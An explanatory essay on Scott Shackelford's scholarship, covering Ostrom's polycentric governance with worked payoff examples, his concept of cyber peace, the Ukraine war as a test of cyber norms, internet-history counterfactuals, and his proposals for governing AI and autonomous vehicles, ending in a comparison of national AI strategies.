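# Scott Shackelford on polycentric governance, cyber peace and AI regulation

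## Shackelford's career and the theory of polycentric governance

Scott J. Shackelford is a professor of business law and ethics at Indiana University who writes on cybersecurity, internet governance and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Most of his work applies the theory of polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision centres govern a shared problem and take account of one another. He took it from the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who developed it by studying police departments, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 2009, largely for showing that communities can often manage shared resources without privatising them or handing them to the state. The main question about Shackelford's work is whether a theory built on such cases can guide the governance of the internet or AI.

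### Career

Shackelford earned a bachelor's degree in economics and political science at Indiana in 2005, a law degree at Stanford in 2009 and a doctorate at Cambridge in 2011, according to the expert directory ExpertFile. His early work was on the global commons, the places beyond any state's territory. *The Tragedy of the Common Heritage of Mankind* (2009) dealt with the deep seabed, the Arctic, Antarctica and outer space. At Cambridge he worked on global collective action problems, in which each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed.

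Shackelford joined Indiana's Kelley School of Business in 2010 (Bleizeffer, 2022, *2022 Best 40-Under-40 MBA Professors*). By 2013, he was applying polycentric governance to cyberattacks in an American University Law Review article (Shackelford, 2013). Indiana suited this work because the Ostroms had founded their research centre there in 1973. By January 2017, the centre, now called the Ostrom Workshop, was running a cybersecurity programme that Shackelford and its then director, Lee Alston, had devised (Indiana Daily Student, 2017, *New Ostrom program assesses issues of cybersecurity*). Shackelford became the Workshop's acting director in August 2019 and then succeeded Alston as executive director (WISH-TV, *IU's Ostrom Workshop names executive director*).

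Shackelford's biographies give different titles. Lawfare's lists him as executive director of both the Ostrom Workshop and Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research. On 4 August 2025, he took up a new main post as associate vice president and vice chancellor for research at the Bloomington campus, which the Workshop announced that month. IU Research's leadership list includes him in that role, and Indiana University Bloomington (2025) also lists him as Provost Professor in the Kelley School. It is unclear whether he kept either directorship, so the vice chancellorship and professorship are the safer titles to use in late 2026.

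### What the Ostroms meant

Vincent Ostrom gave the standard definition in *The Meaning of Federalism* (1991). A polycentric system contains many units that are "formally independent of one another", choose to take account of each other, and do so through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution. Because of the second condition, ten agencies that ignore each other are fragmented rather than polycentric. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, add that the decision centres must operate under an overarching set of rules. This condition is hard for the internet to meet, because states disagree about what its overarching rules are.

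The definition does not favour small units as such. During fieldwork in Indianapolis, the Ostroms found that medium-sized police departments did better than both neighbourhood departments and large municipal ones. They concluded that the scale of governance should match the scale of the task.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) dealt with common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and which one user's consumption reduces for others. The familiar prediction, the "tragedy of the commons", is that users will overexploit such a resource until they ruin it. She compared communities that had avoided this for generations with others that had failed, and drew out eight features that the durable ones tended to share:

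- Boundaries are clear. People know who may use the resource and where it ends.
- Rules fit local conditions, and what users get out is in proportion to what they put in.
- Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- The users themselves, or people who answer to them, do the monitoring.
- Sanctions are graduated: light for a first offence and heavier for repeated or serious ones.
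- Users have cheap and legitimate ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities recognise the users' right to organise.
- Where the resource is part of something larger, governance is nested, with rules arranged in layers that support one another.

Ostrom called these "design principles" but reportedly came to regret the term and suggested "best practices" instead. They are regularities she observed in institutions that lasted, and copying them does not guarantee that a new institution will last.

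### Ten firms and a shared network

A small example with invented numbers shows what several of the principles do. Ten firms share a network. Each can pay 3 to secure its systems, which gives every firm, including the payer, a benefit of 1, because attackers can no longer use that firm's machines against the rest. If *k* firms pay, each payer gains *k* − 3 and each non-payer gains *k*. A firm that pays alone loses 2. If all ten pay, each gains 7, but a firm that doesn't pay while the other nine do gains 9. Whatever the others do, a firm that doesn't pay saves 3 and gives up a benefit of only 1, so no firm pays and none gains anything.

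Letting the firms talk doesn't by itself change these payoffs, and a firm that promised to pay still gains 2 by breaking its word. But if the firms face the same choice every year, they can agree to pay for as long as everyone does and to stop for good after the first default. A defaulter then gets 9 instead of 7 this year, and 0 instead of 7 every year afterwards. Keeping the promise is worthwhile unless the firm discounts the future so heavily that it values each year's gains at less than two-ninths of the previous year's.

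The arrangement works only if the firms can see who defaulted, and its punishment falls on nine innocent firms as well as the guilty one. Monitoring and fines address both problems. Since a defaulter gains 2, a fine deters it when the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds 2. The fine must therefore exceed 2 if detection is certain, and 40 if the monitor catches one default in twenty. If monitoring costs the group 10 a year, or 1 per firm, each firm still nets 6, but getting firms to pay for it is another collective action problem. Ostrom's irrigators often solved this with almost no extra effort, because a farmer waiting for a turn at the water was already watching the neighbour who had it.

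The arithmetic makes a less obvious case for *graduated* sanctions, since a first fine of 1 still leaves a calculating defaulter ahead by 1. Starting with a small fine makes more sense if some defaults are mistakes, or if firms are willing to pay provided they are not the only ones. A light penalty then warns the offender that someone is watching and reassures the other firms, and the prospect of heavier penalties deters repeat defaults.

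If all ten firms were identical, a government could get the same result by ordering them all to pay. Letting the firms write the rules is better when they differ. If one firm runs old equipment that would cost 12 to secure, and securing it produces a total benefit of only 10, a uniform order wastes 2. The other firms may well know this when a distant regulator does not.

### From the seabed to the internet

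According to the blog Technology Liberation Front's summary of a 2012 interview, Shackelford came to cyberspace through his work on collective action problems in Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space. He had found polycentric governance effective there and noticed similarities between those resources and the internet. He contrasted this bottom-up approach with the more state-centred one gaining ground in forums such as the UN's International Telecommunication Union.

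In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, Shackelford (2019) starts from the way economists classify goods, by how easily an owner can exclude others and whether one person's use leaves less for the next. An iPad is a private good because exclusion is easy and only one person can use it at a time. National defence is a public good because neither is true. An online community that sets its own terms of entry is closer to a club good. The "Internet of Everything", Cisco's phrase for the network that links people, processes and data as well as devices, contains all of these, and he argues that such mixtures are normal.

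Parts of cyberspace behave like an overused pasture. Spam takes up bandwidth, and a denial-of-service attack crashes a website by flooding it with requests. Unlike a fishery, cyberspace can grow when somebody adds a network, but Shackelford argues that growth also creates more openings for attack. In his book proposal *Cyber War and Peace*, Shackelford (2017) was more open about the difficulties. He called cyberspace an "imperfect fit" with the global commons, rivalrous in theory but not in practice at a global scale. He described it as at best a "pseudo commons" made up of many clubs.

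That concession seems right, and it limits the analogy. In the ten-firm example, the firms fail to supply security that would benefit all of them and that isn't used up, which makes it a public good. Shackelford's firms have to be induced to contribute, whereas Ostrom's fishers had to limit their catch. Both problems involve the same bad incentive, and monitoring or sanctions may help with either. But rules about who may harvest, and how much, have no obvious counterpart for the firms.

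### Which principles carry over

Shackelford says that only some of the eight principles apply to the Internet of Everything, and he discusses most of them in turn. He has the most trouble with boundaries. Smart devices connect into smart homes and smart homes into smart cities, so there is no natural boundary between members and outsiders. He proposes dividing the network into smaller communities, or using new technologies such as blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, to create trust among strangers. In the later chapter version of *Governing the Internet of Everything*, he is cautious about blockchain, noting that no blockchain has scaled far enough to search the whole web and that anyone who controls more than half of a blockchain's processing power can compromise it.

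He mostly documents a failure of proportionality. He cites research finding that when companies announced a cyberattack in which they lost customers' financial data, their shares fell by about 1.1 percent on average over three days. Firms whose boards showed no sign of attention to risk did six percentage points worse. He argues that if attacks cost firms so little that they do not invest in security, the market has failed and some regulation is necessary. This inference is reasonable, but it supports a larger role for the state rather than self-governance.

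The principle of user participation carries over better. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers, writes many of the internet's technical standards. Shackelford also points to the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to the Paris Call, an international declaration on trust and security in cyberspace. Engineers, companies and governments are well represented in such efforts, but people who buy smart doorbells are not, even though Ostrom's principle is that most of those affected should have a say.

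His examples of monitoring look weak. One is the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in which more than sixty companies had agreed not to let their products be used in attacks on civilian infrastructure, with Microsoft as a possible monitor. Unlike a farmer watching the water gate, a company that promotes a norm may be unable to see what its competitors do and may have no duty to report its own conduct. The other example is litigation such as *LabMD v. FTC*, which he thinks is helping to define "reasonable" security. In that case, a federal appeals court threw out the Federal Trade Commission's order in 2018 because it did not tell the company specifically what to do.

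For sanctions, he mentions proposals to give the commission larger penalties and more resources after the 2018 Facebook breach, but larger penalties are not the same as graduated ones. He says little there about low-cost dispute resolution. Nesting fits best, because state, federal and international law already overlap online with industry standards. He is referring to this layering when he calls the internet polycentric.

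In the chapter version, Shackelford replaces this principle-by-principle test with two related frameworks from the Ostrom tradition. A researcher using them describes the resource, the community and the rules in use, then the "action arena" where people make decisions, and finally the results. Decisions happen at three levels. In his cyber examples, judges settle the meaning of "reasonable care" at the constitutional level, regulators and legislators make policy at the collective-choice level, and firms and households act at the operational level. This approach is useful for locating a gap in the rules but does not show how to fill it.

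### Objections and replies

Private companies, which are subject to national laws, own much of the internet's infrastructure. Shackelford accepts this but argues that polycentric governance never required common ownership, since private and national control can coexist with communal management. He is right about the theory. But one of his examples of community governance is Reddit's volunteer moderators, whose powers the company can take away, whereas members of an irrigation association can rewrite its rules.

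Scale is the harder problem. Ostrom's best cases were small communities whose members knew each other, and by October 2018 the internet had more than four billion users, many of them anonymous. Suppose the ten-firm example had 1,000 firms instead, and each payment still produced a total benefit of 10, or 0.01 per firm. If everyone pays, each firm still gains 7. But a firm that doesn't pay now comes out 2.99 ahead, up from 2 with ten firms, and it costs every other firm only 0.01, which is too little for anyone to notice or bother to punish. If anonymity cuts the chance of detection to one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 299 to make paying the better choice.

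Shackelford concedes that such a scale "stretches the utility" of the framework, and says this is why most researchers have looked at subparts or clubs. That focus makes some sense, because among the original ten firms, four that can bind one another gain 1 each even if the other six never pay. But the six outsiders get 4 each for doing nothing, and their machines stay insecure. A club can discipline its members, but it can't do much about devices that belong to others. In Shackelford's own example, the Mirai botnet, attackers took over smart devices whose owners had taken no care and used them to knock out major internet services, harming companies that had no relationship with those owners.

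He seems to recognise this, because he does not defend pure self-organisation. In the 2019 article, his "best-case scenario" is bottom-up governance with a role for "centralized coordination" against free riders. In the chapter, the central element becomes "common standards and baseline rules". Both versions require someone to impose a minimum on those who would not adopt it voluntarily, and he is ambivalent about who should do so. He presents California's 2018 law requiring "reasonable" security in connected devices as an example of how legislation can have unintended consequences, but later in the chapter he recommends California as a promoter of new norms.

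Many centres may also work badly together. Shackelford lists gridlock and the lack of a defined hierarchy among the disadvantages, and adds that loose networks of institutions can leave out the weakest parties, as some climate arrangements omit the poorest countries. In a 2020 paper, Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel, researchers connected with the Workshop, examined when polycentric governance is sustainable and looked within such systems for the causes of dysfunction, including poor coordination.

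The example of the ten firms can illustrate both failures. If each authority demands a separate security audit costing 3, and only the first audit improves anything, each firm gains 7 with one authority, 4 with two and 1 with three, but loses 2 with four. Vetoes cause gridlock. If all ten firms must consent to a rule and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the rule passes only about 35 percent of the time.

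The usual reply is that the Ostroms never promised otherwise. Shackelford quotes the legal scholar Daniel Cole's remark that "there are no institutional panaceas", and Cole's reading that the Ostroms' commitment to polycentricity depended on context. Bruns, in *Governing Complexity* (2017), likewise says that thinking in polycentric terms does not mean assuming that polycentricity always beats hierarchy. On this view, individual failures don't refute the theory, but Shackelford has to show for each problem that many centres would do better than the alternatives. He mostly argues that the Internet of Everything is too complex for any single forum to govern. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the existing collection of forums governs it any better. He tends to cite the existence of pledges, standards and councils as evidence, and offers less on whether attacks became rarer or less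 damaging where they were in place. He admits that success "will be difficult to ascertain" and that the frameworks he borrows leave their criteria for judging outcomes largely undefined, and he proposes cyber peace as the criterion.

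## Cyber peace and the lessons of internet history

Cyber peace is Shackelford's term for a just, secure and sustainable cyberspace. In *Exploring the Meaning of "Cyber Peace"*, Shackelford (2014) called the absence of attacks "negative cyber peace". He argued for a positive version in which institutions at several levels work together to protect rights and spread access as well as security.

The distinction between negative and positive peace comes from Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace studies. In 1969, Galtung defined violence as whatever causes the gap between how things are and how they could have been. By this definition, someone who dies of tuberculosis today is a victim of violence because treatment exists, while someone who died of it in the eighteenth century probably was not, because nobody could have prevented the death. A ceasefire therefore brings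 only negative peace. Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen apply this idea to technology in the introduction to their edited volume *Cyber Peace* (2022). They argue that the more technology can do to relieve suffering, the more harm results from not using it.

The editors define positive cyber peace as a polycentric system that respects human rights, spreads internet access and good security practices, strengthens multistakeholder governance, and promotes stability and sustainable development. Multistakeholder governance means that governments, companies, engineers and civil society share in decisions. The aim is to reduce cyber war, terrorism, crime and espionage to "levels comparable to other business and national ...", so the definition doesn't require attacks to stop. The editors describe this as a continuing process with no end point.

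### Who used the term first

In a profile for a Bloomington magazine, *IU Prof Is 'Thought Leader' In the Fight for Cyberpeace*, Dorfman writes that Shackelford "helped coin" the term "cyber peace" while working on his first book. Others were already using it. In 2007, an Egyptian women's peace movement launched a Cyber Peace Initiative to promote internet safety among young people. The World Federation of Scientists presented a broader concept at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences in December 2008 and adopted a declaration on "cyber stability and cyber peace" the following August. Hamadoun Touré, head of the International Telecommunication Union, then published a book with the federation, *The Quest for Cyber Peace* (Touré, 2011).

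Shackelford doesn't claim to have been first. He and his co-editors credit the Vatican event with crystallising the concept. They also mention a use as early as 2005, citing a chapter by the international relations scholar Renée Marlin-Bennett in their volume *Cyber Peace*, but she says there that the term entered the lexicon around 2008. The Egyptian programme is the earliest user that any of these writers clearly identifies, and the federation seems to have been the first to develop a general concept.

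The positive content of cyber peace also predates Shackelford. Henning Wegener, a former German ambassador who wrote the chapter on cyber peace in Touré's book, wanted an absence of "indirect constraints" as well as of direct violence, and the federation's first principle was the free flow of information. Shackelford added the link to polycentric governance in 2013. Touré wrote the foreword to Shackelford's book the next year.

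### Why no single remedy is enough

In *Managing Cyber Attacks in International Law, Business, and Relations*, Shackelford (2014) argues for combining remedies that each fall short alone. A comprehensive treaty would face political resistance and be hard to enforce, and governments would first have to agree on what counts as a cyber weapon. He also worries that a single treaty or institution could crowd out good practices that companies and communities develop. Individual states can't solve the problem because attacks cross borders and private companies control much of the network. Markets and voluntary groups don't always spread good security practices either, so he wants regulators to use a mix of "laws, norms, markets, and code".

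In his 2014 essay, Shackelford proposed a forum of the leading cyber powers, modelled on one for the largest greenhouse gas emitters. It would begin with norms to protect finance, air traffic control and energy. He wrote that governments could impose sanctions on those who attacked such systems, strengthen legal assistance treaties, and create forums to prosecute attackers whom national courts could not or would not try. They could also put cybersecurity into trade and investment agreements. Companies and others could give away security tools and open-source encryption.

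This is less bottom-up than the theory suggests, since almost every item needs governments to act and several need treaties. His objection is to relying on one grand treaty. Jody Westby, another contributor to *The Quest for Cyber Peace*, had called that idea "nonsense" but wanted states to amend the UN Charter, the NATO treaty and the Geneva and Hague conventions, which they had already ratified. Wegener thought that verifying cyber arms control was practically impossible, but that cyber peace still needed a legal framework to define a breach. That seems a fair challenge to Shackelford, because graduated sanctions also depend on a shared understanding of what counts as an offence. His crowding-out argument is weaker, because a treaty that sets minimum rules can leave companies free to do more, and he gives no example in his essay of one that stopped them.

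His later work gave states a larger role. In a 2014 article with Amanda Craig, he wrote that nations must take responsibility for their own networks and help developing countries secure theirs. In *Toward a State-Centric Cyber Peace* (2016), Shackelford and Kastelic started from a "growing consensus" that nations bear increasing responsibility for security, and looked for governance trends in 34 national cybersecurity strategies.

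### Cyberspace and other frontiers

*Governing New Frontiers in the Information Age* (2020) returned to Shackelford's early comparison of cyberspace with Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space. He hopes that arrangements that kept the peace on one frontier can guide the governance of another.

The precedents had some advantages that cyberspace lacks. Twelve governments negotiated the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, and each may inspect the others' stations. When governments agreed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, only a few could reach orbit, and launches were hard to hide. Cyberattacks are cheap, many groups can carry them out, and most of the evidence sits on private networks. As a partial remedy, Rob Knake and Adam Shostack argue in the edited volume that a collection of independent data-gathering tools could give the public trustworthy evidence of cyber violations, much as public seismographs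 detect nuclear tests as well as earthquakes.

Climate change is a closer parallel because it also involves many private actors and no central enforcer. Shackelford and colleagues compare the Paris Call of 2018 with the process that led to the 2015 Paris climate agreement. But parties to the climate agreement must report their emissions, whereas the Paris Call is not binding.

### How cyber peace is meant to come about

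In *Inside the Global Drive for Cyber Peace*, Shackelford (2020) examined how lessons from UN peacekeeping could apply to the internet and reviewed the main diplomatic and corporate efforts to promote cyber peace. These are mostly attempts to establish norms, or shared expectations about proper conduct, which may or may not be legally binding. Shackelford and his co-editors later adapted the volume's introduction from a version of this article.

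More than 50 nations signed the Paris Call on the day of its launch, and by early 2020, 77 nations and over 600 companies had joined. Microsoft had already proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians. In UN talks in March 2021, about 150 countries agreed on norms for state behaviour, including protection for civilian critical infrastructure. These eleven norms came from a smaller UN expert group in 2015.

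Shackelford and colleagues hope that voluntary commitments will eventually become enforceable. One route is customary international law, the binding rules that arise when states generally follow a practice out of a sense of legal obligation. But many states don't behave as the norms prescribe. Frédérick Douzet, Aude Géry and François Delerue conclude in the volume's ninth chapter that states' wish to keep their offensive capabilities makes cyber peace hard to achieve. The historian Jason Healey said in 2014 that the US government liked the internet's "Wild West" because it allowed more attack and exploitation.

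Due diligence may be more promising. For a state, it means taking reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm others. This helps victims because they need to prove only that a government knew of an attack and failed to act, not that it ordered the attack. Touré had proposed a similar pledge in 2011 not to shelter attackers, alongside a pledge not to strike first. A poor country may lack the means to comply, which is one reason to help developing countries with security. For companies, due diligence means managing cyber risk as carefully as other business risks.

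Human rights limit what governments may do in the name of security. Shackelford supports strong encryption and, according to Dorfman, opposes government demands for backdoor access to people's data. Jessica Steinberg, Cyanne Loyle and Federica Carugati write in their chapter that states can hold back cyber peace by digitally repressing their own citizens. A government could follow every norm against attacking foreign infrastructure and still use its network to persecute dissidents.

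The CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 with corporate funding, is the non-governmental part of the plan. Dorfman called Shackelford one of its "thought leaders", and Indiana University helped define its mission. The institute focuses on protecting civilian infrastructure from sophisticated attacks, and its staff argue in the volume for greater accountability in cyberspace. Marlin-Bennett replies that responding quickly to attacks keeps systems running but doesn't create peace. An independent institute could still provide some of the monitoring that rival companies can't, though it may find it harder to criticise the companies that fund it.

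Two other contributors, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, question whether fewer cyberattacks always mean more peace. They used a wargame survey experiment and a case study to argue that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis. A leader who must respond to a provocation can disrupt a network instead of launching a missile. If they are right, banning all such operations could make shooting wars more likely. Shackelford cites their work in one of his essays on Ukraine but notes that other studies suggest the opposite.

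### Ukraine as a test

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, less than a year after the UN agreement, which it had joined. Shackelford's *How the War in Ukraine is Impacting the Prospects for Cyber Peace* cites an April 2022 Microsoft report that documented 237 cyber operations. He writes that about 40 percent of the attacks targeted critical infrastructure, often in coordination with physical strikes.

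Shackelford draws two lessons from the war in Ukraine. The first is that familiar measures such as information sharing and public-private partnerships can work even against a sophisticated state, since Ukraine blocked many of the most damaging attacks with help from NATO and technology companies. The second is that the norms failed. In *The Impact of the War in Ukraine on the Prospects for Cyber Peace*, Shackelford (2022) concedes that years of work on them had "not held back the ambitions of Vladimir Putin", and that peace of any kind is "not the default setting".

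Defenders share an interest in security and can cooperate without the attacker's consent. Their difficulty, like that of the ten firms, is to stop free riding. Russia, by contrast, wanted the attacks to succeed. The war is therefore some evidence for polycentric defence, though Russia's choices may also explain the limited damage, and Microsoft took part in the defence it reported on. The war offers little support for the idea that shared norms can restrain a determined aggressor.

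Shackelford proposes using some of the penalties on Russia to enforce the cyber norms, in line with Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions. This would be hard to do, because a state that already faces severe sanctions for an invasion has little more to lose by attacking a power company's computers. A separate penalty would deter such attacks only if governments held it in reserve and made clear that its use would depend on Russia's conduct online.

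### Measuring cyber peace

Marlin-Bennett doubts that the four parts of the definition belong together. One concerns rights, another concerns the spread of a technology, a third is a preference for one form of governance, and a fourth combines technical stability with sustainable development. Drawing on the peace researcher Paul Diehl, she adds that many elements of positive peace lack data and indicators, and that some definitions confuse peace with its causes. She would also leave ordinary cybercrime to the police, because a peaceful society can still have thieves.

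Shackelford's most serious problem is that he confuses peace with its causes. He wants to use cyber peace to judge whether polycentric governance works, but he defines cyber peace as a polycentric system with multistakeholder governance. A country with a state-run network, few attacks and universal access would fail by definition, while a polycentric arrangement would meet part of the definition regardless of its results. A fair test would leave the form of governance out of the definition and measure only security, access, rights and development.

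In the essay on Ukraine, Shackelford suggests Cyber Peace Goals, modelled on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and a Cyber Peace Index, but he doesn't say what either would contain. In the edited volume, he and Anne Boustead explain that data are scarce because researchers struggle to observe security decisions and to identify the population they want to study, and because organisations often have no incentive to publish what they know. They recommend partnerships with companies and wider publication of data.

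The definition doesn't include weights for its goals, and choosing them is a political judgement that better data wouldn't settle. Suppose an index covered only security and rights. Country A scores 90 for security and 30 for rights, and country B scores 55 and 60. With equal weights, A leads 60 to 57.5. If rights count twice as much as security, B leads about 58 to 50.

The aim of reducing cyber threats to the level of other risks is the easiest part of his account to measure. Insurers could compare losses from cyberattacks with those from fire or theft. But this would measure only the harm from attacks, and so only negative cyber peace.

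### What if the internet had been different?

*Forks in the Digital Road* (2024), which Shackelford wrote with the internet engineer Scott Bradner, looks for lessons in decisions that shaped the network. The authors identify points at which people could have chosen differently and ask where the other choice would have led. CircleID's *Book Review* lists five:

- What if the internet's designers had built in encryption from the beginning?
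- What if Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, had taken a different form?
- What if Tim Berners-Lee had patented the World Wide Web?
- What if the US government had not helped to establish ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, in 1998?
- What if it had not launched "a new era of cyber conflict" in 2006? This presumably refers to the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme with the Stuxnet worm.

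The publisher's summary, which appears in Stanford Law School's *In Print*, also includes a question about the structure of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet.

The encryption question illustrates the method. In *Forks*, a talk that preceded the book, Bradner (2020) described the relevant design choices. In the early 1970s, engineers decided to send data in datagrams, chunks that each carry an address and usually some content. The network didn't have to keep track of a conversation, so it could send the next datagram by another route if a link failed. Around 1975, they separated delivery from reliability. The network would only try to deliver datagrams, and the computers at each end would check that everything had arrived. People could then invent new services without asking a network operator for permission. But nothing in the basic design hid the content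 from machines along the way or proved who had sent it.

If the computers at each end had encrypted and authenticated everything, eavesdroppers would have seen addresses but not messages or passwords, and impersonation would have been harder. But encryption would not have removed software flaws, prevented floods of unwanted traffic or stopped people from handing their passwords to criminals. The Mirai botnet, which took over devices that still had their factory passwords, would have worked just as well over encrypted connections.

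It is also doubtful that the designers could have done it. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, became public only in 1976. The US government adopted a standard cipher in 1977, but by 1998 a purpose-built machine could break it in under three days. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption until around the end of the 1990s. Somebody would have had to vouch for who owned each key, and that would have put a powerful authority at the centre of a decentralised network.

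These burdens might have changed which network technology won. Bradner attributes the spread of TCP/IP partly to a cheap version that the US military's research agency paid Berkeley to develop between 1981 and 1983. Its main rival, OSI, was largely designed for networks run by telephone-style carriers, and many governments required its use. If encryption had made TCP/IP slower, more expensive and illegal to export, OSI might have won. Telephone companies might then have run the internet, and it would not necessarily have been safer.

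Counterfactuals of this kind can show that an alternative existed and how a choice led to its immediate effects, but they are much less reliable about what the world would look like decades later. If a secure early internet had needed good ciphers, freedom to export them, affordable computing and a trusted keeper of keys, and each independently had a 70 percent chance, the chance of getting all four would have been 24 percent. The patent question has better evidence, because an early competitor of the web tried something like the alternative. In 1993, the University of Minnesota announced licence fees for some users of that competitor, Gopher, while the web's software became free for anyone to use. Gopher soon declined, although the web's technical advantages probably contributed.

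The choice of decisions is also subjective, and Bradner said that his own list was "unlikely to be anyone else's". Some items on it fit awkwardly with a preference for bottom-up governance. The US National Science Foundation allowed only TCP/IP on its research network, which forced manufacturers to support it, and its ban on commercial traffic there encouraged companies to build their own networks. But the US government failed to impose OSI and dropped the requirement in 1995. This history supports mixing central decisions with local experiment but does not show what the mixture should be. Shackelford and Bradner end by asking for "more experimentation and less theorizing" about governance. Klaus Stoll, who reviewed the book for CircleID, thought their final chapters showed the need for more theory.

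### The brief link to AI

These works contain little about AI. Stoll noted with approval that *Forks in the Digital Road* never mentions it. Shackelford and colleagues use biometrics and blockchain as their examples when explaining why cyber peace must change with technology.

In the edited volume's AI chapter, Tabrez Ebrahim warns of an arms race towards a "cybersingularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence in cybersecurity. He argues that a global AI service corps could offset the harm from economic competition between states. The editors summarise this proposal without endorsing it. The proposal faces the same difficulty as the norms did in Ukraine, since a state that expects to win the race has little reason to share its best people. In separate articles, Shackelford makes his own case for governing AI, relying more on polycentric governance than on cyber peace.

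## Applying polycentric governance to AI

Shackelford set out his approach to AI in the article *Governing AI*, written with Rachel Dockery, a cybersecurity and privacy researcher at Indiana's law school. Shackelford and Dockery (2019) wrote that state, national and international regulators were considering AI rules with "little sense of how their efforts can build on and reinforce one another". They called for new approaches to nested governance, particularly among the United States, the European Union and China. The Cornell Journal of Law and Public Policy published the article in 2020. H2O's online law-school casebook, *AI and the Law*, assigns three sections of the article as an overview of corporate and international AI governance.

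By that description, AI had many decision centres in 2019, but they did not take account of one another, as Vincent Ostrom's condition requires. AI governance was closer to fragmented, and the authors hoped to make it polycentric.

Nesting the three powers is harder than nesting a city inside a state, because no authority stands above Washington, Brussels and Beijing. They would have to create the outer layer themselves, perhaps by agreeing on a common safety test or accepting one another's results. They face the same incentive as the ten firms with the shared network, since each would benefit if the other two restrained risky AI but may also gain by regulating its own companies less strictly.

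### Self-driving vehicles, layer by layer

Shackelford and Dockery pay special attention to autonomous vehicles, which are a good test because several layers of authority already govern cars.

The first layer is the company, which decides how the software responds to uncertainty and how much testing is enough. A company that tests less can reach the market sooner, but a fatal crash may damage trust in its competitors' vehicles too. Leaving safety to companies therefore creates another collective action problem.

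Traditionally, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, set safety standards for building vehicles, and American states regulated how people operated them. Browne (2017) argued in *Self-Driving Cars* that the new vehicles would break down this division because software takes the driver's place. A rule about how much room to leave a cyclist, for example, is a traffic law that also becomes a design standard when software is driving.

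States and cities took the lead in governing automated vehicles. In *The Road to Successful Governance of Automated Vehicles*, Brown, Rodriguez and Hoang counted 29 states and the District of Columbia with laws on these vehicles by about 2018, when the federal transport department had issued only voluntary guidelines. Boston and Portland had their own policy frameworks. Polycentric governance is supposed to work this way, with local authorities acting on a problem the national government has left alone and others learning from the results.

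Letting each state set its own rules can also make it hard to design a vehicle that is legal everywhere. If each of the 50 states independently has a 5 percent chance of requiring something incompatible with a design, the chance that the design is legal in all of them is only about 8 percent. A manufacturer can program a car to follow each state's speed limits, but it can't give the car different brakes in each state. The Ostroms' finding that the scale of governance should match the scale of the task would suggest national rules for the hardware and more local freedom over where and when the cars may drive.

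Industry wants the national layer to do more. Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, urged federal regulators to use their existing powers to bring autonomous vehicles fully into the national fleet. He is a former acting head of NHTSA and now the chief legal and policy officer of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, though he wrote in a personal capacity. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would establish federal authority over vehicle design and override state laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). The bill's stated purpose covers the vehicles' "design, construction, and performance." "Performance" could matter most, because a broad reading would include much of what states now regulate as driving.

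Governance is less developed at the international level. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) mentions the updating of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to cover autonomous vehicles. The convention binds most EU countries, but neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Congress can settle a dispute between NHTSA and California, but nobody can settle one among the three powers that Shackelford and Dockery most want to nest.

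### What national AI strategies have in common

Shared norms might eventually supply part of that missing layer. In *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?*, Shackelford, Asare and colleagues (2022) searched national AI strategies for areas of agreement that could lead to new norms and eventually to customary international law.

They began with the American strategy, which they thought lacked a clear timeline, measurable milestones and enough money. President Trump's 2020 budget included nearly $1 billion for non-defence AI research, while Shanghai alone planned to invest $15 billion over ten years. They also warned that talk of an "AI race" could encourage countries to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. In their introduction, however, they describe a race whose winners may dominate AI for decades.

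For the comparison, they used content analysis, a method that draws conclusions from texts by coding or counting what they contain. The abstract refers to more than forty national strategies, but according to a footnote, 27 were included in the word count. When a country had several documents, the authors normally counted only one, because many of the others covered a single subject and would have skewed the results. They excluded regional strategies, so the EU appears only through its member states. They also left out countries, such as Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, for which they had no published strategy to analyse.

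The documents ran from 3,214 to 65,708 words, in English or official translation. The authors listed keywords for each of seven themes, counted them with a word parser, and treated the totals as a "rough proxy" for what each strategy focused on. They also read the documents for meaning and context.

Public benefit and accountability were by far the most prominent themes. Healthcare, education and transport were the most common examples of public benefit. The paper concluded that countries were generally similar in how many words they gave each theme, and that this was a strong reason to pursue global cooperation. Its closer reading found much less agreement on policy.

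| Theme | How the policies differed | A broad term in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Uruguay wanted public-sector algorithms and training data made available; India preferred explanations to disclosure of code | "open" |
| Accountability | China planned supervision from design to use; Denmark would first apply existing law and look for gaps | "framework" |
| Security | China wanted AI for policing; France warned about mass surveillance | "security" |
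| Privacy | Canada treated privacy as a human right; Russia's strategy did not mention it | "private", often in "private sector" |
| Fairness | New Zealand's document proposed more diverse developers and data; Sweden's discussed bias only briefly | "ethical" |
| Human-centred design | Austria's called for respect for human rights; Japan's stressed social acceptance | "human", as in "human resources" |
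| Public benefit | India hoped to widen access to healthcare; Singapore planned fully automated immigration clearance | "public", often in "public sector" |

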